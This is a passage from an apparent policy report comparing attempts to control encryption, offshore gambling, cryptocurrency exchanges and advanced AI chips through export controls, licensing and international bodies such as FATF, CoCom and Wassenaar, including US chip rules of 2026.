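| George Washington University, 1999 | Not counted | 805, from 35 countries |
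| Harvard-based survey, 2016 | 865, from 55 countries | 546 |

The 2016 figures come from *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), which was modelled on the 1999 survey. Researchers counted whatever products they could find, and Schneier and colleagues found very few products in both surveys, so the fall from 805 to 546 does not mean that foreign supply shrank. About 44% of the foreign products in 2016 were free, according to Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report*.

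Counting products is a poor way to judge their quality. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had brochures for more than 800 products but physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them. When the National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals, it found a British product that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one with a "super-password" supplied by the seller. American products weren't necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

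The committee also distinguished between separate security programs and encryption built into software that people already use. Foreign security programs were plentiful, but a study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found no general-purpose software with encryption from foreign manufacturers. Somebody determined to hide a message could therefore get encryption easily in 1996, but an office worker would probably use it only if it came with their email program or browser.

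The number of products is a poor measure of foreign availability, because a determined user needs only one good program that anybody can copy, and even hundreds of programs may make no difference to an office worker if they are awkward to use.

### What the controls delayed

Supporters of the export controls pointed out that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and foreign firms had not replaced the strong encryption products that Americans couldn't export.

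Encryption was also rare in the United States, where people could legally buy any strength they wanted, which suggests that many users weren't interested. But the comparison is imperfect, because the export rules weakened products sold there too. Companies made about half their sales abroad and saved money by supporting a single version. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops, but far more Americans used the downloadable version, which was limited to the exportable level. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't.

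The controls on encryption did little against major powers, which designed their own ciphers. They would have been more useful against smaller governments, companies and individuals who relied on ordinary commercial software. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread and wanted to delay it. The controls helped keep strong encryption out of much mass-market software for most of the 1990s, so its eventual spread alone does not make them a failure.

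Outsiders can't tell whether the delay did more good than harm, because the value of the intelligence is secret. The delay left businesses less protected. The Council described a break-in at a multinational company's office in China, in which intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export restrictions had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site.

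Some of the industry could also move abroad. An American company could legally sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, which would add the encryption and resell the product. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund Chinese scientists to develop encryption software, which could have been stronger than anything the company could freely export. Neither the Council nor the product surveys measured how much development moved abroad, so nobody can calculate a leakage rate.

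### The rules that survived liberalisation

President Clinton took most civilian encryption off the munitions list in late 1996 and put it under the Commerce Department, but strong products still needed export licences. A larger change in January 2000 let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. People who published source code openly only had to notify the government of the code's web address. Exports to countries under broad American sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea, remained restricted.

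Many reporting duties remain. Companies still have to classify their products, and some have to file annual reports. The government reviews certain sensitive products, such as powerful network equipment, before companies can export them freely, and it collects sales reports on some of them. In 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring notification for published source code that uses standard methods.

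The government had thus mostly given up trying to delay encryption but kept some of its ability to monitor the industry. A reporting rule can work for companies with products and sales records even when a rule against copying cannot.

### Flaws left by weak encryption

The 1992 export conditions limited the key that scrambled a message to 40 bits, and they also limited the step before it, in which a browser and a website agree on that key. This step usually relies on very large numbers, and exported software could generally use numbers of no more than 512 bits. The lengths of these numbers are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possibility.

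Websites supported the weak "export-grade" settings so that foreign browsers could connect, and many programmers left them in place after 2000. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using an export-grade key, then break it in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys.

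Two months later, researchers announced a similar flaw, Logjam, in another method of agreeing on keys. It affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Most of the vulnerable sites relied on the same 512-bit number, so an attacker who spent about a week on calculations for that number could then break individual connections in about a minute.

Software companies removed the old settings, and nobody knows how often criminals or spies had used them. The programmers who kept obsolete code share the blame, but the code existed because of a licence condition, and it endangered users, including Americans, 15 years after the government relaxed the rules.

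### Orders to companies in 2025 and 2026

Governments that want access now mostly pressure the large companies that store data or carry messages. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly given Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to iCloud backups, photos and other files only on users' devices. When it is on, Apple cannot read those files even if a judge approves the request.

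Apple stopped offering the feature to new British users that month but kept it available everywhere else. The company said it had never built a backdoor and never would. Its iMessage and FaceTime services stayed end-to-end encrypted in Britain, meaning only the people communicating hold the keys.

The Trump administration objected to the order, and in August 2025 its intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. A month later Britain reportedly issued another notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) describes the second notice as apparently limited to British users. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) recounted in their judgment of 19 November 2026 that Apple's first legal challenge had ended because circumstances changed, and that the company had brought a second in July 2026.

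The same judgment officially confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security, but newspapers had already reported the notice repeatedly, citing British officials, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) explains. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027.

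Britain has got part of what it wanted without Apple building a new way in. New users can't turn the feature on, so Apple still holds the keys to their backups and can answer lawful requests. Existing users will have to turn it off eventually, but Apple had set no deadline by late November 2026. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police and intelligence agencies.

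The order does not stop anyone from encrypting a file with a free program before uploading it. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned that investigators could get in. That is plausible for people who never change their settings, but less so for people who had already turned on Advanced Data Protection. The government could use its own records to test the claim, by comparing how often warrants for iCloud data produced readable files before and after Apple withdrew the feature.

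Canada is considering similar powers in Bill C-22, which the House of Commons passed in June 2026 and which went to a Senate committee in October. The government says that companies could refuse a demand that would create a "systemic vulnerability", according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026). *Decrypting Bill C-22, Part III* (Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt, 2026) criticises the limits of that safeguard. The police complain that the bill's encryption provisions would hardly change what they can obtain, according to *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026). Nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say the same provisions would put every user at risk.

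Signal, an encrypted messaging service, is among the companies that have threatened to leave Canada, according to Global News' *Signal, DuckDuckGo among firms weighing Canada exit over lawful access bill*. If it left, the government would lose a company it could serve with orders, while some Canadians would probably find ways to keep using the program. The European Union has avoided this conflict for now. In July 2026 it extended a scheme that lets messaging companies look for images of child sexual abuse, but exempted end-to-end encrypted apps (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026).

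### Four features that defeated control

**Free copying** defeats even perfect customer checks, because one approved customer who posts the program online can supply everybody else.

Encryption also needs no scarce input like the enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. The encryption program PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but the largest open-weight AI models need much more hardware.

In the early 1990s, American officials could not cut off the supply of encryption by controlling American firms, because foreign programmers could also write good ciphers. But American companies dominated the browsers and operating systems that most people used, so export controls could delay ordinary use long after PGP had spread abroad. A government may therefore control how a technology reaches the mass market even if it cannot control who has it.

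Controls on encryption became politically unsustainable mainly because legitimate demand for it was strong. Banks, shops and software companies needed encryption to do business online. As internet commerce grew, each year the controls remained cost these businesses more, and they had the money and political influence to press for an end to them. By contrast, governments keep their bans on images of child sexual abuse, which are also free to copy and need no scarce input, and most large websites and payment companies help enforce those bans.

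## What happens when other countries set weaker rules

Most governments ban images of child sexual abuse, so there are few countries a website that hosts them can move to. Gambling sites and cryptocurrency exchanges can choose from many countries, and some governments encourage them to come.

Activity can leak out of a country in three ways. Customers can turn to a foreign supplier, as many Indian players did after the ban on money games. Suppliers can move abroad and keep serving their existing customers. Equipment or code can also leave, as mining machines left China, and people elsewhere can then continue the activity without the original supplier.

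| Rule | Customers use a foreign supplier | Suppliers move abroad | Equipment or code moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on supply at home | Open, unless the government also blocks sites and payments | Open | Open, unless exports are banned too |
| Licence for firms based in the country | Open | Open, and moving frees the firm from its conditions | Open |
| Licence for any firm with customers in the country | Open if foreign firms ignore the rule | Closed on paper, because the duty follows the customers | Open |
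| Customer checks | Open wherever foreign firms check less | Open | Open once an approved customer passes on a copy |
| Export licence | Open if another country makes the product | Open if the firm develops the product abroad | Harder for goods, barely affected for published code |

Suppliers lose their reason to move abroad only if a country requires a licence from everyone who serves its customers, wherever they are based. This still relies on foreign companies obeying the rule, and they may have no office in the country for the government to search and no bank account there for it to freeze.

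### Licences for other countries' gamblers

From 2016 the Philippines licensed online casinos and bookmakers to take bets only from foreigners outside the country. Many of the players were in China, where online gambling is illegal. The licences partly undid China's ban, because Chinese police could close a casino in Shanghai but not a studio in Manila that streamed live casino games to the same players with the Philippine government's permission.

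A country that hosts such firms earns *R* from them in fees, taxes and jobs. They do harm *h* inside its borders, and other countries may impose a cost *P* on it for hosting them. A government that looks only to its own interest will stop when

*h* + *P* > *R*.

The harm to players abroad does not appear in the condition at all.

In the Philippines, *h* grew until the government banned the operators. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. announced the ban in July 2024, saying that they had moved into scams, human trafficking, kidnapping, torture and murder. Senators blamed corrupt regulators and payoffs to local officials, according to ABC News. Marcos's *Executive Order No. 74* (2024) stopped new licences and renewals and gave every operator until 31 December 2024 to close. It cited a finance ministry study which found that crime and exploitation outweighed the industry's benefits. It also said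 that the industry's reputation was driving away investors and tourists, but did not mention the foreign players' losses.

A law signed in October 2025 made the Philippine ban permanent (Cabato, 2025, *Marcos signs law making Pogo ban permanent*). The ban closed a licensing hub but did not necessarily stop the gambling. The 2024 order also required police to pursue unlicensed operators harder, and a firm that left Manila could look for another host country.

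Curaçao, a Caribbean island in the Kingdom of the Netherlands, gave up its old system because *P* rose. Four companies held master licences and controlled the sub-licences used by other gambling firms, according to Intelium Law (2025). Thousands of betting sites operated this way with minimal oversight, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Overhauls Gambling Regulation After Years of Criticism* (2025). The law required online casinos to verify players' identities, but when the island's Public Prosecutor's Office settled with some that had not, it noted that no one had held the industry to account under that law before.

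In 2020 the Dutch government made its Covid aid to Curaçao conditional on reforms that included cleaning up gambling, Thomas-Akoo reported. Curaçao's parliament passed a new gambling law in December 2024 by 13 votes to 6. A public authority now licenses companies directly, supervises their software suppliers and publishes a register of licensees.

The reform made Curaçao's competitors more attractive. Drapii, in *Curacao Gambling Regulation Overhaul*, writes that price-sensitive operators have been looking at Anjouan (an island in the Comoros), Kahnawake (a Mohawk territory in Canada) and the Isle of Man. It is unclear how many have moved. If operators do move, *R* rises for the remaining hubs each time one reforms, so the last few may be the hardest to persuade to reform.

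Singapore treats firms that serve only foreigners almost the opposite way the old Philippine system did. A cryptocurrency firm incorporated there needs a licence even if all its customers are abroad, and the regulator will grant one only in "extremely limited circumstances", according to FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026). The regulator thinks criminals are more likely to misuse such firms. Singapore also depends on its business as a financial centre, so a scandal could cost it far more than it would earn in licence fees.

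### Licensing by the customer's location

Until 2014 a bookmaker in Gibraltar could take bets from Britain under a Gibraltar licence. Since November of that year, any company that takes bets from people in Britain has needed a British licence, wherever it is based. A month later Britain also began taxing remote gambling by the customer's location. Many firms kept their offices in Gibraltar, but this no longer exempted them from British rules or duty. Licensed firms still take most British bets, so most large companies evidently preferred getting a licence to losing the market.

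Many countries do not license foreign cryptocurrency exchanges that serve their residents. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) requires countries to license exchanges incorporated within their borders, but lets them decide whether to license foreign ones. In FATF's 2026 survey, 39 of 114 jurisdictions covered both kinds of firm, while 50 covered only those created or located at home.

A location rule needs a test for when a foreign firm is serving the country. Argentina treats an exchange as doing so if it uses an Argentine web address, has arrangements to receive residents' money, aims its services at them or earns more than 20% of its worldwide turnover from them. The European Union makes an exception for a customer who approaches a foreign exchange entirely unprompted. This means European regulators do not have to claim authority over every website in the world, but, by design, it also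 lets some customers reach foreign suppliers.

Many foreign firms ignore or dispute the rules of countries they sell to. Before Britain tightened its rules on cryptocurrency advertising in 2023, its financial regulator surveyed 150 firms about their readiness, and 24 replied. New Zealand wrote to 20 offshore exchanges that seemed to have customers there, and 12 answered that its money-laundering rules did not apply to them because they had no presence there.

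Japan did better with Binance. After a warning from the regulator, Binance bought an exchange that was already registered in Japan, moved its Japanese customers there and made them prove their identities again. By the end of November 2023, it had stopped letting them trade on its global site. Other exchanges ignored repeated Japanese warnings, so the rule seems to work mainly on companies that want to operate legally in Japan.

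Even an exchange with a local office may not give investigators what they need. Some exchanges in Spain told the authorities that the customers under investigation belonged to a branch in another country. The "branch" turned out to be a separate data-processing company with no licence, which denied that a foreign authority had any right to question it. India tries to prevent this by requiring each exchange to have a compliance officer based in India with unrestricted access to customer records.

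### Enforcing a licence against a company abroad

Regulators can put pressure on an offshore site that ignores them by restricting how its customers pay. In 2006 the United States barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets. PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, was listed on the London stock exchange and had shareholders to answer to, and it left the American market at once. PokerStars, which was privately owned, took the risk of staying and gained many of PartyGaming's customers. The payment rule benefited PokerStars for almost five years, until American prosecutors charged its founder and others in 2011, alleging that they had disguised players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls.

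Offshore exchanges get around payment controls in similar ways. In India, they take deposits through the national instant payment system and route withdrawals through locally registered exchanges. Elsewhere, some pose as an ordinary customer to open an account at a licensed exchange, then use it to trade for all their users. Such an account may be detectable because it trades far more than one person would. A bank or exchange that looks for this pattern can do more about offshore firms than a regulator can by sending letters to offshore jurisdictions such as the Seychelles.

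Governments also block websites and apps. By March 2026 Britain's financial regulator had issued more than 2,300 alerts about illegal cryptocurrency promotions, had over 1,000 scam websites taken down and sent Apple and Google more than 60 requests to remove apps. These numbers measure the regulator's effort, but judging whether it worked would require counting how many British customers the cryptocurrency exchanges lost. Blocking apps probably works better than blocking websites, because two companies run the main app stores.

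Prosecution works best for a country that companies need to do business with. Binance and OKX pleaded guilty in the United States even though they had run their main exchanges from abroad (OKX's operating company is in the Seychelles). Both needed customers, banks or business partners with ties to the American financial system. New Zealand has no comparable leverage over them.

A smaller country usually needs help from the government where the firm is registered. In one case, regulators in the Cayman Islands noticed links between a local cryptocurrency firm and companies in Abu Dhabi's financial centre. The two authorities shared information and found that the owner had been overriding controls against money laundering. The Cayman Islands cancelled the firm's registration, while Abu Dhabi imposed $8.85 million in penalties and banned the owner. Each authority could have done less if the other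 had collected its fees without enforcing its rules.

### FATF's list and what it has achieved

FATF relies mainly on publicity, since it cannot fine a country. It publishes a "grey list" of countries it is monitoring because of weak controls on money laundering, and a shorter "black list" that includes North Korea and Iran. Banks elsewhere respond by examining customers from a listed country more closely or dropping them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the foreign capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. That is a large *P*, and private banks impose much of it without waiting for governments to agree on sanctions.

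The Philippines was on the grey list from June 2021 to February 2025, so it was under this pressure when it abolished its offshore gambling licences. The executive order cited money laundering and the industry's effect on foreign investment. The listing may therefore have contributed to the decision, though the crimes at home were reason enough.

On cryptocurrency, the pressure has produced laws slowly. FATF extended its standards to the industry in 2019. By April 2026 assessors had rated 149 jurisdictions on them:

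| Rating | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1% |
| Largely compliant | 51 | 34% |
| Partially compliant | 64 | 43% |
| Non-compliant | 33 | 22% |

The share in the top two groups was 30% a year earlier. Only the Bahamas has full marks. It received them in 2022, the same year that FTX, a large exchange based there, collapsed in one of the largest frauds in financial history. These ratings assess whether a country has the required laws and powers, and are weak evidence of whether anybody uses them.

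Only one of FATF's 40 recommendations covers cryptocurrency, and the lists also reflect a country's record as a whole, so a government can do badly on this one without much fear of being listed. Belgium, a member from the start, was rated non-compliant on it in 2025.

A country can also satisfy the standard by prohibiting the business. The share of surveyed jurisdictions with a full or partial ban rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026. A ban may appeal to a government that has nobody qualified to supervise an exchange, but FATF warns that an unenforced ban is a risk to the global financial system.

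FATF pays special attention to its own members and to other places with a lot of cryptocurrency business, which together account for about 97% of the world market. That share reflects where exchanges operate under today's rules, though, and an exchange that wants to avoid stricter ones can move to the places that make up the other 3%. Also, 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not answer the 2026 survey.

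### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Export controls on equipment fail if one supplying country does not apply them. The United States and its allies tried to prevent this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they used from 1949 to 1994 to keep advanced technology, particularly computers, from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty behind it, but Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

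The evidence from Cold War export controls is mixed. Of the 17 members of CoCom, the Western export-control group, only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after the first sale, so smugglers could route a computer through a third country. The early lists of restricted goods even included typewriters. Soviet ministries wasted much of what their agents obtained. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Olympic committee all competed for the same IBM computer. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, but central planning probably explains much of that.

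In CoCom's most famous failure, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied equipment in the early 1980s that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Japan's trade ministry had registered the machine tools as older models not on the control list, and Norway's had recorded the Norwegian part of the order as spares for a civilian plant. The United States punished both suppliers. According to Galeev and Sastry, this was the only evasion that brought a strong American response, and rivalry with Japanese industry was part of the reason.

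CoCom's members had several reasons to comply anyway. Many feared the Soviet army, so selling it better weapons technology would have endangered them directly, and *h* was high. They also depended on the United States, which could end aid under the Battle Act of 1951 to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's request to export a listed item. And in the early decades member countries made the best computers, so a Soviet buyer refused by all of them could not get a comparable one elsewhere.

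The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and has few of these advantages. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and *dual-use* goods (goods with both civilian and military uses). Each government then decides for itself whether to grant a licence. A member that refuses a sale of a listed item may have to tell the others, who can still make the sale without facing a set penalty.

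All members must agree to any change to the lists. In 1998 they agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they dropped that limit two years later, after American policy had changed. Russia is a member and can veto changes, even though many other members have wanted to deny it technology since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and several allies have responded by adopting similar controls outside the arrangement on items such as quantum computers. This restores some of CoCom's unity, but these countries have no common body to settle disagreements.

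### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to get international agreement on AI when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had presented the country as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In November 2026 he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

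- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

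| | Who takes part | Who decides a case | Cost of breaking ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | 205 jurisdictions in its network | National regulators, reviewed by outside assessors | Grey-listing |
| CoCom | 17 allies | Every member had a veto | American sanctions or lost aid, seldom imposed |
| Wassenaar | 42 states, including Russia | Each government | None fixed |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | G20 members, and perhaps others | Not yet settled | None announced |

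Any small island can host gambling companies, but few countries have companies that can build frontier AI, so a deal among a handful of governments could cover nearly all the leading developers. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to join, and those two are rivals. CoCom's members shared a common opponent, whereas the G20, like Wassenaar, has opponents among its members, and it works by consensus.

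The United States also could not easily press China to comply, as it once pressed its allies. Galeev and Sastry point out that China, unlike the Soviet Union, sells to the whole world and can retaliate by withholding materials such as rare earths. Britain has less leverage than either country. It plans to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, it is asking other countries to accept safeguards that it has not written into a dedicated law.

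The third aim, independent checks, could give the compact something like FATF's assessments. Publishing the results would matter only if someone acted on them, as banks do with the grey list. For instance, governments could refuse to buy AI services from developers in countries that do not allow the checks. Without such a consequence, *P* is close to zero, and the compact would depend on each government's view of its own interests.

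Those interests differ between the four aims. An AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as much as any other, so a government that took the danger seriously would have its own reason to keep the first promise. Good evidence about the risk might then do more than a penalty to secure compliance. Misuse is more like the case of the Philippine casinos. If criminals use one country's models to attack hospitals in another, the host earns the revenue while foreigners suffer most of the damage. A penalty is therefore most needed for the promise to keep AI away from bad actors.

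## Licensing AI chips and rented computing power

Britain's proposed compact needs other governments' agreement, but the United States has been able to act largely alone because American companies design most of the chips used for advanced AI. Since October 2022 it has required a licence to sell the most powerful of these chips to China. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to many of the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

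### Why chips are easier to control than code

AI chips lack most of the features that made encryption hard to control. An approved customer cannot copy them for others, so a developer that wants 10,000 chips has to obtain 10,000. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China makes its own AI chips, but they are slower and its factories produce far fewer.

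Large clusters are also hard to hide. At 2025 prices, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $3 billion. With their servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough to power a small city.

Small numbers of chips are much easier to miss. A server with eight chips fits on a pallet, looks like other servers and keeps its value, so a buyer can resell it. A customer can also leave the chips where they are and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia even though nobody could sell it those chips without a licence.

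### Between a ban and a licence

Under the October 2022 rules, officials reviewed most applications to sell advanced AI chips to China with a presumption of denial, which made the licensing regime close to a ban. The rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did AI calculations as fast as the H100 but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In late 2023, BIS extended the rules to cover chips like the H800 and began to require licences for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

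In January 2025 the departing Biden administration published a plan to license chip sales worldwide, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Eighteen allies and partners could buy freely. Most other countries would get a fixed allocation of computing power, and licensed shipments would count against it. A data-centre operator could apply for a separate allocation, as BIS explained in its guidance. Chip and AI executives said the plan would hold back development, and European Union officials feared losing access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan, so the worldwide licensing regime never operated. The administration formally rescinded most of the plan in November 2026.

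The administration then relaxed the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. An exporter has to meet several conditions before it qualifies:

- Its shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments to American customers.
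- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for Americans.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.
- The buyer checks its own customers, so that prohibited users cannot rent the chips. The application lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review. The estimate gives some idea of how much the earlier policy had discouraged them from applying.

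The volume cap lets China receive up to a third of all H200s sent to China and the United States combined, with no fixed limit on the total. If American customers bought a million, Chinese customers could buy 500,000, enough for 12 clusters the size of the one the imaginary start-up rented for its large training run. BIS said the aim was to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. A government that wants to stay ahead could accept this arrangement, but one that fears what any developer might do with so many chips could not.

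By the start of 2026, the law treated the same chips very differently depending on where a Chinese company used them and whether it owned them.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Before 2026 | From January 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the most powerful chips for use in China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Buy H200s for use in China | Presumption of denial | Case by case | Case by case |
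| Buy H200s for its own data centre abroad | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Rent chips in somebody else's data centre abroad | No licence needed | No licence needed | Case by case above a threshold |

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires chip suppliers to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies a "significant volume" of computing power. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Exporters, chip factories and data centres must investigate who owns their customers, so the rule combines a licence with a know-your-customer duty. BIS decides applications case by case.

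A volume becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of chip speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below this threshold by dividing a cluster among several buildings. According to the paper, the duty also applies if a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later takes on Chinese customers, and American chips in foreign-made servers are not exempt.

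Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them. If they do neither, they "face future export restrictions". The threat of restrictions gives the United States leverage over foreign firms that gambling regulators and most financial regulators lack. A data centre operator in Kuala Lumpur may have no American office or bank account, but it will want Nvidia's next chips. In the condition *p* × *V* > *G*, *V* is the value of all its future supplies.

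Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. The exemption spares online shops and social media companies, but someone then has to establish what a customer is running, which may be difficult if the customer disguises it.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. American-owned companies are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. A Brazilian cloud company must therefore wait for a licence to buy chips that an American-owned competitor in São Paulo can buy without one. The rule also tightens the checks that chip factories must make before producing advanced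 chips for designers in restricted countries.

The Commerce Department can add more countries to the five. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. For a country that earns money by hosting data centres for Chinese customers, this raises *P*, the cost that other countries impose on it. The threat is probably strongest against a country like Malaysia, which has a large electronics industry to lose.

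The text leaves an obvious gap because its licences cover only exports and transfers abroad. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has pointed out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

It is also unclear how consistently officials will use their discretion. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it (BIS, 2026). President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Licences that officials can grant or refuse case by case are useful in trade negotiations, which makes them less reliable as security measures. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls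 to remote access. A statute would be harder for a president to trade away, although officials would still decide who gets a licence.

### What the threshold means in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Shorter numbers take less work to process, so multiplying by length makes chips that use different lengths roughly comparable. If a chip can use several lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

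Nvidia's specifications for the H200 give 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, once the advertised figure is halved to remove a shortcut that skips zeros. Its TPP is therefore

1,979 × 8 = 15,832,

and the threshold is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

The H100 has the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B300 is much faster, particularly with 4-bit numbers, so only about 200 to 220 of them would reach the threshold.

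At 2025 prices, 758 H100 chips would cost about $23 million and draw roughly one megawatt. A cluster of that size doesn't stand out on a power grid, so officials would have to find it through sales records and customer checks.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on its H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. Its cluster was 2.7 times the threshold. A Chinese developer that rented just under 758 chips could repeat the run in about five months. But the start-up's run of 10²⁶ operations, which took 40,000 H100s about 85 days, would take 758 chips more than 12 years. The threshold therefore allows research and the training of modest models without a licence, but a company training a frontier model abroad would need one.

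V3 dates from the end of 2024. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, a developer using the methods of late 2026 could match V3 on 758 chips in about 17 days. Regulators will therefore need to lower this threshold regularly, like the thresholds proposed for developers' licences.

The abandoned worldwide plan was more generous to small buyers outside the embargoed countries. It let each of them receive up to 26,900,000 units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without an individual licence, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is equivalent to about 1,700 Nvidia H200 chips.

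### How many chips reach China anyway

SemiAnalysis has published the largest estimate of smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

Part of their evidence comes from a mismatch in customs records. China records the country where its imports were made, while Taiwan records the country its exports are shipped to. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese, but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The value of servers that China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports sending.

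The mismatch alone proves little, because the same customs category covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. The servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. They calculated from trade statistics that at least $11 billion of such equipment moved this way that year.

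At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, only 20% to 30% of the number implied by 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and from routes that these statistics miss. Nanos and colleagues believe that the largest source is re-exports from the United States, but much of their evidence is private data that the firm sells to subscribers. They give a minimum but no range.

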